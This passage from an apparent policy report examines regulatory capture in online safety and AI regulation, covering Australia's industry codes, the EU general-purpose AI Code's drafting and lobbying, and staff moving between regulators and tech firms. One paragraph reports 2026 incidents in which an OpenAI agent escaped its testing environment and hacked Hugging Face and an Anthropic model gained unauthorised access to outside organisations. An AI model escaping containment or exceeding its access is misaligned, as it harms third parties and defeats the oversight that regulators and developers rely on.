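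The Commissioner had some reasonable replies. The judge accepted that the Act does not expressly make the categories mutually exclusive. DIGI had submitted drafts of both codes, so X's own association had taken part in the process for messaging services. The Commissioner argued that a company could belong to two sections and be consulted through both, and that the Act should be able to accommodate new technology. She warned that X's reading would let companies choose their own rules. The judge answered that a service's category is an objective matter, so a company cannot choose it, and that the Act divided the industry into sections partly so that companies would know which rules applied.

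The reply about DIGI is stronger than the judgment acknowledges, because the same association would have spoken for X either way. But eSafety did not publish a draft containing the clause that extended the standard to X, so nobody outside eSafety could comment on it. X argued that this made the standard invalid, but Raper did not decide the point. The judge also did not decide whether the Commissioner should first have found the social media code deficient, or whether the clause displaced industry codes further than the Act allows. Raper thought it inappropriate to rule on the standard's validity after deciding that it did not apply to X.

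The standard therefore remains in force for messaging services, and the Commissioner can still write a standard when industry's draft for the same section fails, as she threatened to do in the second round. But she lost a way to override a code after registering it. She can still replace the social media code, but she must first find it deficient and give industry time to repair it. Because a weak code is now harder to undo, a sensible regulator would ask for more before registering one.

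The case also bears on capture because the regulator tried to be stricter than the law allowed, and the obstacle was the statute, not any closeness between officials and companies. A 2018 government review by Lynelle Briggs had already found co-regulation insufficient and proposed a power to write standards where codes fell short. Parliament granted the power but kept codes as the first step. Whatever the reasons for that choice, it favoured industry's role, and the test for capture set out earlier assumes that choice rather than evaluating it.

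### The Rickard review and the new duty of care

By the time of the judgment, the government was preparing to abolish the code scheme. Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of Australia's consumer regulator, had reviewed the Act. Her report, the Australian Government's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2024), recommended giving online services a general duty of care to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, similar to employers' duty under workplace safety law. Under her proposal, eSafety would write codes on particular aspects of the duty where it saw a need.

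Rickard wanted the regulator to "hold the pen" and to consult companies, academics and campaign groups on its drafts. She expected this to be quicker and to save the associations a great deal of work. Parliament would also be able to strike down the codes. She did not give capture as a reason for the change, although she recommended elsewhere that companies change their auditors at least every five years to avoid it.

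The first round only partly supports her argument about speed. Industry's codes took fourteen months from notice to registration, and eSafety's standards took twelve months from refusal to final text, even though eSafety could build on the drafts it had refused. eSafety would most clearly save time if it could write standards without first having to try industry codes.

She also opposed safe harbours, meaning provisions that treat a company as having met its wider duty if it follows the code. She argued that better ways of protecting people will appear before anyone updates a code, and that a safe harbour would give companies less reason to adopt them. Without a safe harbour, though, companies would be less certain of what the law requires and would have less to gain from following the code. Rickard answered that a company worried that a new safeguard would breach a code could ask eSafety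 to approve it. She also acknowledged a risk that codes would multiply until nobody could keep them up to date.

Perhaps the most important part of her proposal was that eSafety could enforce the duty even where no code existed. In the bargaining model, this raises the value of the status quo. If a general duty were worth 60 instead of 20, a regulator with a 60 per cent chance of winning in court would insist on a draft worth at least 68, up from 52. For a regulator with a 90 per cent chance, the minimum would rise only from 73 to 77. The duty therefore helps most where a regulator's power to write detailed rules is in doubt.

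Low penalties had been another weakness. Rickard reported that the highest penalty under the Act in 2024 was A$782,500, a trivial sum for a company like Google. She proposed a maximum of A$50 million or 5 per cent of global turnover, whichever was greater. Parliament raised the maximum to A$49.5 million before the second round of codes was complete.

On 14 April 2026, the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) accepted the duty of care but supported regulator-made codes only "in principle", a label the government used where it agreed with the aim but might prefer another method. The government wrote that the duty "may be supported by rules made by Government", which Parliament would scrutinise. In May, the Australian Government's issues paper *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) proposed that the Minister either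 make the rules or direct eSafety to make them.

Rickard's plan would have moved the drafting of codes from industry to the regulator, whereas the government's plan gave the Minister control over drafting. Companies that want softer rules would then have more reason to lobby the Minister, who also has to think about elections and relations with the United States. There is a democratic case for this arrangement, since ministers answer to Parliament more directly than regulators do, but industry could still influence the rules.

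The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), an exposure draft published on 8 September, would repeal the whole division of the Act on industry codes and standards. The repeal and the new duty of care would both begin twelve months after royal assent. The draft would also give the Commissioner new ways to check what companies tell her. She could use fictitious accounts to test services and, where lawful, to generate material with AI. Approved university researchers could use such accounts too, and companies could be required to give them data.

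The House of Representatives amended the bill, and in November the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on it. Its report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists risk assessments, age assurance, fictitious accounts and researchers' access to data among the main provisions in its table of contents. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November after the government reached a deal with the Greens. The law covers providers of AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

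The bill seems to have become tougher on its way through parliament. The law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) gave the maximum penalty in the September draft as A$109 million. By November, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported a maximum of 5 per cent of global revenue, and ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) put the possible fines in the billions of dollars. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University quoted by So, said people harmed by a platform's design could also sue the company themselves. The original plan had left enforcement to the regulator. A right to sue gives the public some protection if a future regulator becomes too lenient.

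### Failure or first stage

The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* reports that Rickard's review found the existing approach, including the codes and standards, had delivered important protections but could no longer deal with the scale and complexity of online harm. The official view of the plan to repeal the codes therefore lies somewhere between saying that co-regulation failed and saying that it did its job and made way for something better.

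The case for failure rests mainly on the process. Industry's opening drafts were inadequate in both rounds, and codes or standards did not cover every section until more than two and a half years after the first notices. If the final Act keeps the exposure draft's timetable, the repeal cannot happen before late November 2027. A repeal then would mean that the chatbot rules that took effect in March 2026 had lasted about twenty months, after fourteen months of negotiation, and that AI services had to submit at most one annual compliance report under them.

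Several facts support the other reading. Rickard asked industry and eSafety to finish the second round because she did not want the work to go to waste, and the rules protect people while the government prepares the new system. The new law also keeps some of the codes' main tools, such as risk assessment and age assurance. In June 2026 the trade publication Biometric Update reported, in *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws*, that the government planned to incorporate existing codes and standards into the duty during a transitional year. But the transitional clauses in the September draft did not carry the codes over, so officials would have had to write anything they wanted to keep into new rules.

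There were also reasons for the duty of care besides the codes' performance. Reset.Tech Australia's *A duty of care in Australia’s Online Safety Act*, which summarises a roundtable of 21 experts in March 2024, notes that campaigners had been asking for such a duty since 2019. That was two years before Parliament passed the Act under which industry wrote its codes. Britain and the EU had meanwhile adopted laws that make companies manage risks across their whole service, and Rickard wanted Australia to align with them.

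The codes were probably a useful first stage because they gave Australia enforceable rules on chatbots before the general duty existed. But drafting them was slow and depended heavily on a regulator willing to refuse industry's drafts. No one yet knows whether the codes made children safer, and the scheme may end before anyone can measure that.

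## How AI developers took part in writing the EU code

Unlike Australia's codes, which limit what a chatbot may produce for a child, the EU's GPAI Code covers the severe risks of the most advanced models themselves. The companies that build those models took part in the drafting, which makes the Code the closest existing case of co-regulation in frontier oversight. Independent experts wrote the text, whereas industry associations wrote Australia's codes, and people still disagree about how much the companies influenced the experts.

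### What Article 56 of the AI Act provides

Article 53 of the AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that stem from what those models can do. Both articles give little detail, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply it.

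The idea seems to have come from national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to "un-tested norms" for these models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Negotiators then added codes to the Act during closed talks, although neither the Council nor the European Parliament had included them in its own version. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, blames company lobbying for weakening the binding duties at that stage. If that is right, the lobbying influenced the mandate in a way that the test for capture misses.

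Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate the drafting of the code. If the AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, find the finished code adequate, signatories can rely on it to show compliance. The Commission may also adopt a formal act that gives the code "general validity" throughout the EU. Lawyers are unsure what that would mean, but it might rule out every other way of showing compliance.

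Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but does not prove that it does. Companies that follow an official European technical standard, by contrast, are legally presumed to comply. Still, the Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and focus on checking whether they follow the code, and it may reduce their fines if they do. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

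The Commission's power to write common rules was an uncertain fallback, but the Act's general duties would have applied even without a code. The status quo therefore had some value in the bargaining model described earlier. But unlike an Australian code, the European one binds only those who sign it, so the drafters needed the consent of the companies they were trying to constrain.

### The drafting, from July 2024 to July 2025

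The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened a consultation that drew 427 submissions. It appointed 13 unpaid experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally. Most of the experts came from computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers.

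Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary at the end of September 2024. The chairs produced drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025, and took written comments after each. The text grew from 36 pages to 66 between the first and second drafts, and the third came as four separate documents. The final code appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the Act's duties for these models took effect.

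Model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations, about 350 of which had no access to these workshops. Participants told the investigators that they never received the workshop minutes the organisers had promised to circulate.

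Everyone else took part through plenaries and written comments. Before each plenary, participants submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During the meeting, participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, only react with emojis. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not receive one, so she wrote down names as they appeared on screen and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

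In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Other participants did outnumber developers in the plenaries, but a company with a policy team and a seat in a small workshop can have more influence than a hundred plenary participants responding with emojis.

### Two provisions from draft to final text

The campaign groups also obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft set out their objections to the drafts. The table compares two of those objections with successive versions of the code.

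| | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Copyright checks on third-party datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | A systemic risk that providers must assess and reduce | Providers carry out "copyright due diligence" |
| Google and Microsoft | Move it to the optional risks | The copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On the optional list | Providers make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
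| Final code, July 2025 | Not one of the four risks that the code names as systemic | No separate measure |

The third draft required providers to examine the risk of discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Under the final code, every signatory to the safety chapter must address the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which can include discrimination. But the provider makes the first judgement, much as Australian chatbot companies do when they choose their own tier.

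The drafters could have had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but even a fairly simple model can discriminate in hiring or lending. The definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so drafters acting in good faith could also have kept the second draft's approach.

Dataset checks matter because a company that obeys copyright limits when collecting material from the web could get around them by using a dataset someone else has collected. The third draft asked providers to find out whether the software used to collect such a dataset had followed robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what automated collectors may copy. The final copyright chapter is more favourable to companies on this point because it has no separate measure on other people's datasets, though it does cover the provider's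 own collection, the model's output and complaints from rights holders.

The developers probably did worse on the rules for infringing output. The third draft asked for "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of such output, while the final text calls for appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent it. The campaigners could not have known this when they published their investigation in April 2025. They also said the third draft replaced a ban on infringing uses with a requirement to make reasonable efforts. But the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who criticised the draft for going too far in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), reported that it still required providers to prohibit such uses in their terms and conditions.

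### What the lobbying papers can prove

The drafts show that the companies got some of what they asked for in their papers. Google and Microsoft used the same sentence on discrimination, so they either coordinated or took it from the same source, perhaps a trade association.

It is much harder to show that their lobbying caused the changes. The two companies had sent these papers to national governments, which had little influence on the drafting because the AI Board set up its steering group only at the end of 2024. The companies presumably made the same points to the chairs in the workshops, but outsiders cannot check this without minutes.

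Political pressure could also have produced the same result. In February 2025, a month before the third draft, US Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised at the same summit that the code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the code a week earlier. Kroet (2025) reported in April, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. That letter came too late to affect the third draft, but it could have affected the final text.

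Another problem is that the investigators looked for successful requests. Suppose the companies made 200 requests, campaign groups made 200, and the chairs accepted 40 from each side. An accurate list of the companies' 40 successes would look damning even though the chairs had treated both sides alike. A fair comparison would also count the failures and give more weight to the requests that mattered most. It could start with the 427 submissions to the first consultation, but much of the companies' later input is not public. The chairs also signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

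Neither provision clearly meets the test for capture set out earlier. The change on discrimination may have departed from the Act in industry's favour, but the definition of systemic risk could be an innocent explanation. Dropping the dataset checks is even harder to call a departure, because the Act requires a copyright policy but doesn't mention such checks. The investigation does establish that industry had better access and won some important changes, which is a good reason to publish the minutes.

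### Privileged access and its defenders

The best defence of the workshops is that the Act gives model providers a more direct role than other groups. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society, academics and other experts "may support the process". Providers are also the only companies that have to meet the duties the code covers, the only ones that can sign it, and the ones that know most about how their models work. Even Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, a critic of the process, told the investigators that it could look like a compromise, since the AI Office had included civil society groups when the Act did not require it to.

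One of the co-chairs of the copyright group has since added that chairs were free to meet anyone who asked. Europe's standards bodies write technical standards by consensus, which makes it easy for company representatives to block a text. The chairs did not need consensus, so they could adopt rules that some or even most participants rejected, and according to this co-chair they did. The AI Office didn't always like the results either. A co-chair has an obvious interest in defending the work, but this account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chairs simply wrote what they were told.

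The same co-chair writes that the final text already reflected the red lines of all the key actors, including the providers, because otherwise they could not have signed and approved it within three weeks. This weakens the defence, because a chair who can overrule hundreds of participants may still be unable to overrule the five or six companies whose refusal to sign would make the code pointless. One campaigner told the investigators that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

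There was good reason to include providers in the discussions, because the chairs needed to learn from engineers whether a test was workable. The case for excluding others is weak. Some of the discussion may have involved trade secrets, but neither that nor the need for engineers' advice explains why other participants did not get even edited minutes, or why campaign groups had to wait for their own workshop until most of the text was settled.

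### The consultants

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help with the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that on 4 June 2025 the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules.

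Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and named it a partner of the year in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code. Accenture, which sells generative AI services and calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. The campaigners' investigation found that CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though Kroet does not describe CEPS as part of the complaint. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and may comment on CEPS's research priorities.

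The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that might affect the work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, was more cautious than they were. He told them that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He called the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked.

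How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Organising meetings gives little control over a text, but summarising hundreds of submissions for overworked volunteers gives a good deal, because a point left out of the summary may never reach the person drafting the rule. Nobody has shown that the consultants slanted anything, and Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. The Commission could have largely avoided the problem by having its own staff write the summaries.

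The Ombudsman does not seem to have prioritized the complaint. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three open inquiries into AI, none of which concerns the consultants.

### The complaint that the drafters went too far

Ebers argued almost the opposite. He thought the third draft imposed duties that the Act does not contain, and that the Commission had no power to add to the Act by approving a code. His main example was a requirement that providers have outside evaluators assess the riskiest models before release. The Act requires providers to test their models, but not to use outside evaluators. He also objected to both copyright measures discussed above, including the weakened dataset checks that campaigners considered a surrender.

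Ebers also blamed the procedure. Detailed rules govern how Europe's standards bodies work, but Article 56 says little about how to draft a code. He said this left academics, many without legal training or experience of technical standards, in charge of a text that would guide enforcement. He overstated some of his criticism when he wrote that Parliament had no meaningful input and the member states had no oversight. The chairs met a working group of members of Parliament and consulted the AI Board before the second and third drafts.

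The two complaints are compatible, because a text can exceed the statute on one subject and fall short of it on another. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in its lobbying paper, and Google and Microsoft also argued that it went beyond the Act. But the final code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, which would have been an obvious thing to remove if the companies had controlled the drafting. Keeping it is the strongest sign in the text that the chairs were willing to impose a real burden. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that search for a qualified evaluator without success. These exceptions may turn out to be wide, and the providers largely decide whether they apply.

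### Who signed and who refused

The AI Office and the AI Board found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Other counts are 24 or 26, and the Commission updates its list as it confirms signatures.

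Meta did not sign the code. Its chief lobbyist had warned in early 2025 that it would not sign without significant changes, and the changes it got were evidently not enough. Google had also cast doubt on its participation, but signed. Meta's refusal can be read as evidence that the code was demanding, or that a large company loses rather little by not signing.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission accepted this and told xAI to show by other means that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright. The Act expressly allows a partial signature only in the reverse case, where the provider of a less risky model leaves out the duties on systemic risk. No signatory has a reason to challenge the Commission's decision in court. But once companies can choose among chapters, the drafters of a future version will find it harder to offer them a concession on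 copyright in exchange for a stricter rule on safety.

The signatories have since set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. This could be useful because much of the code depends on words like "appropriate", and companies that interpret them together may be less likely to compete by choosing lenient readings. The taskforce also gives the companies and their supervisor a standing forum for settling what those words require. Its rules of procedure and list of members are public, but outsiders would benefit more from knowing which interpretations it has agreed on and whether anyone argued for stricter ones.

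The AI Act also created bodies with a wider membership. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a group of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. A separate Advisory Forum includes civil society and industry. In November 2026 its members elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Neither body can change the code, but both give the AI Office informed advice from people who do not work for the model providers.

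### The Ombudswoman's inquiry into energy reporting

The strongest case that the code departs from the Act concerns electricity. The Act requires providers to keep information on how much energy their models consume, but the code appears to excuse them in some circumstances when the data are missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025 that this exemption violated the Act and made the duty unenforceable, according to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

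Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to answer the point about energy, explain why it could not assess individual parts of a code, and set out how it would decide whether to give the code general validity. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March.

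The inquiry was still under way, with no finding yet, when Anjinho described her office's work on AI to The Brussels Times. Even if she finds against the Commission, the exemption would be evidence of capture only if contact with providers helped to explain it. A simpler explanation, such as haste or the practical difficulty of measuring energy use, might be enough.

The Commission's response to a code could matter more than the exemption. If the Commission can only accept or reject a code as a whole, it will accept any flaw less serious than losing the code. It received the final text three weeks before the duties took effect, so rejection would have been very disruptive. The Australian Commissioner, by contrast, could ask industry to fix particular defects. The EU could get the same advantage by requiring a public assessment of each measure well before the deadline.

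### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Act's duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Mätzler, drawing on experience representing model providers, calls the Commission's approach during that time "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission may gain access to a model, appoint independent experts and conduct proceedings that could end in a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

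The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Questions about copyright also went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

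Some developers of advanced models did not get the safety questions. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already had a "very close dialogue" with some providers in recent months. That could be sensible, since there is little point in demanding what a company has already supplied. But it also means that companies on good terms with the Commission did not face a request backed by penalties, and the public did not learn which companies they were.

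Two incidents that summer tested the friendlier method. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall a model. He added that the Commission was in close contact with both companies (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

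Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarised in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

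This sequence fits the defenders' view of cooperation fairly well. The Commission asked informally, found the answers inadequate and turned to its legal powers within about ten weeks of receiving them. A captured regulator would more likely have accepted the documents. But a request for information puts little burden on a company, and the Commission will face a harder test if the answers reveal a breach.

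The Commission may also lack the legal power to go much further in these cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes them. If they are right, some of the most dangerous behaviour of frontier models will happen before the Act applies. If the Commission then failed to act, that would reflect a gap in the statute, as the Australian Commissioner's defeat over X did, and would not by itself suggest deference.

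In late November, Uuk reported on an open letter from The Future Society, Pour Demain, other groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties rely on the providers' own declarations. That would take more people than the Commission has had so far. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 AI Office staff work on AI safety.

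## Staff who move between companies and regulators

The AI Office needs more people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it supervises. Online safety regulators faced the same shortage and hired from industry. Staff also leave regulators for industry, which usually pays more. People call movement in either direction the revolving door, but hiring from industry and losing staff to it affect a regulator's decisions differently.

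A former employee knows how a company works. Someone who ran a platform's trust and safety team, which writes and enforces its rules on harmful content, can tell a regulator which internal records to ask for and whether an engineer's objection is plausible. But that person may also have friends at the company and share its view of what is reasonable, which Kwak describes as cultural capture. Any such bias would show in the person's decisions after joining the regulator.

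When officials leave a regulator for a company, the months before the move matter most. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. But companies want capable people, and an official can show ability by running a tough investigation, so ambition could also make officials stricter. Another risk is that, after the move, the official still knows how the regulator chooses its cases and what evidence it finds convincing.

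### Ofcom's recruits

Ofcom began hiring senior staff from technology companies before Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act. In April, Ofcom (2022) announced that Jessica Zucker, who had led Meta's misinformation policy team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, would join in June as a Director of Online Safety Policy. In November, Bloomberg's *UK Internet Watchdog Increasingly Led by Ex-Big Tech Executives* (2022) reported that Gill Whitehead had come from Google to head the team regulating search engines and social media, and that Sachin Jogia, the chief technology officer, had been an executive at Amazon. Greenberg's *Ofcom Hires Big Tech Staff to Help Enact New Regulatory Powers* cites a Financial Times report that Ofcom had hired about 350 people for online safety, including senior recruits from Meta, Microsoft and Google.

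Ofcom's explanation is that Meta is a major employer in the field and that people from industry bring specialist knowledge. That is plausible for a regulator that had spent most of its history on broadcasting, telecoms and post. Zucker's first assignment also kept her at some distance from Meta, because she was to focus on video-sharing platforms established in Britain. Ofcom's examples were TikTok, Twitch and Snapchat.

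In December 2024 Ofcom gave its top online safety job to Oliver Griffiths, who came from the Trade Remedies Authority, which protects British industry from unfair foreign competition. The career that Ofcom (2024) describes includes trade negotiations with the United States, corporate law and a financial technology start-up, but no large technology company. Ofcom evidently didn't think the head of online safety had to come from a platform, although Griffiths could rely on colleagues who did.

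Ofcom's board has also included a former Facebook executive, Richard Allan, who sits in the House of Lords as Lord Allan of Hallam. According to Ofcom, he was Facebook's vice-president of public policy from 2009 to 2019. He led more than 70 policy experts there. He was appointed to the board for four years but stepped down on 13 July 2026 because of what Ofcom (2026) called a personal family matter.

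These are the appointments that made the news. A count of all staff by where they worked before would show whether they are typical, but Ofcom has published only parts of such a count. Ofcom reported in *Freedom of Information request* (2024), dated 15 May, that five people who had joined since 2022 came straight from Meta. In a second reply in June, also titled *Freedom of Information request* (2024), it gave the size of its Online Safety Group that March as 202. If all five worked in that group, they made up about 2.5 per cent of it.

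The true share of people who have worked at Meta could be higher, because staff volunteer the information, Ofcom records only their most recent employer, and the figure leaves out the 334 people who joined in 2020 and 2021. It also does not cover Google, Amazon or any other company. Still, it gives little evidence that former Meta employees dominate the regulator numerically. Seniority matters more than headcount, and most of the five held posts between policy associate and policy manager.

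There is less data on departures. In 2024 Ofcom held no information on staff who had left for Meta. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) reported that four people at director level or above had left for a regulated organisation since 2021, "where known". Ofcom also regulates broadcasters, telephone companies and the Royal Mail, so perhaps none of the four went to an online platform. Ofcom did not say how many people at that level left in total, so the figure doesn't show what share of them went to regulated organisations.

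### Commissioners who came from industry

A regulator who has worked in industry can still be strict with a former employer. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, spent about 17 years at Microsoft and then worked at Twitter and Adobe before taking office in 2017. Her office fined X, formerly Twitter, A$610,500 in October 2023 for failing to answer questions about child abuse material, and later fought the company in court over the messaging standard.

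This example is weaker than it looks. By 2023 X had a new owner and had dismissed most of the staff she would have known, so she had little reason to feel loyal to it. Her treatment of Microsoft is a better test, because in December 2022 eSafety publicly criticised Microsoft and Apple for not scanning files in their cloud storage for known child abuse material. A captured regulator could have stayed silent, or at least not named Microsoft.

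Ireland's choice of a data protection commissioner caused much more controversy. The Irish regulator supervises many of the largest American technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2025 the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former executive at Facebook, WhatsApp and Stripe, to a five-year term (Law Society of Ireland, *Extra commissioner for Data Protection appointed*, 2025). She joined two existing commissioners on 13 October.

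The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the process that selected Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, for Ireland's Data Protection Commission lacked adequate safeguards for independence. The European Commission replied that it had no power to act on national appointments, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Ireland's justice department said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment (Irish Examiner, *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*). A former colleague of Sweeney argued that her background could make her a powerful asset to the regulator (Irish Examiner, *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset*).

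Sweeney has made much the same case herself. *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (Bracy, 2026) reports that she told a conference her skills complement those of her colleagues and that she would like more people from industry to join regulators. On her first day, she and the other commissioners agreed that she would take no part in decisions on Meta or Stripe and related matters from the years when she worked there (2015 to 2021 for Meta).

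The promise matters because old cases last a long time in Ireland. The commission has finished 15 large inquiries, and 13 are still in court. But if the dates limit the whole promise, Sweeney could help decide a case about something Meta did last year. Recusal also deals only with loyalty to a particular company. If a commissioner has absorbed the industry's view of, say, how much personal data a company may reasonably use, that view will influence guidance for every platform, even if the commissioner stays out of Meta's cases.

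No one has pointed to a decision by Sweeney that departs from her mandate in industry's favour. Under the test for capture set out earlier, her career could therefore explain such a decision if one occurred, but it is not evidence that one has. The critics can fairly answer that the regulator makes most of its important choices, such as which inquiries to open, out of public view.

### A British privacy regulator leaves for TikTok

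The most prominent recent departure was from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. In 2025 Stephen Bonner, its deputy commissioner for regulatory supervision, agreed to become TikTok's head of data protection in Europe. TikTok was appealing against a £12.7 million fine the ICO had imposed in 2023 for misusing children's data. In March 2025 the ICO had also opened what it called a major investigation into the company.

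The Record's *TikTok recruits senior UK privacy regulator as it battles fine and investigation* reports the ICO's defence that Bonner did not make the decision in either case. According to the ICO, he had some involvement in the new investigation, but it recused him, and he avoided any work that might pose a conflict during his notice period. He also remains under a legal duty of confidentiality.

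The ICO fined TikTok and then investigated it again in the years before he left, which does not suggest leniency. TikTok may have wanted him because he had worked for a regulator that gave it trouble. That fits the theory that companies hire for skill, but the hire also gave a company in a dispute with the ICO someone who knows how the ICO approaches such disputes. Even with a duty of confidentiality that stops him from revealing documents, he can still use his general sense of which arguments work.

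While in opposition, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch had earlier proposed an amendment that would have kept ICO staff from seeking work in the industries they regulated. She described it as a way to probe what the government was doing about the problem. According to Mariano delli Santi of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, her party dropped the idea once in government.

### The EU's envoy for industrial AI

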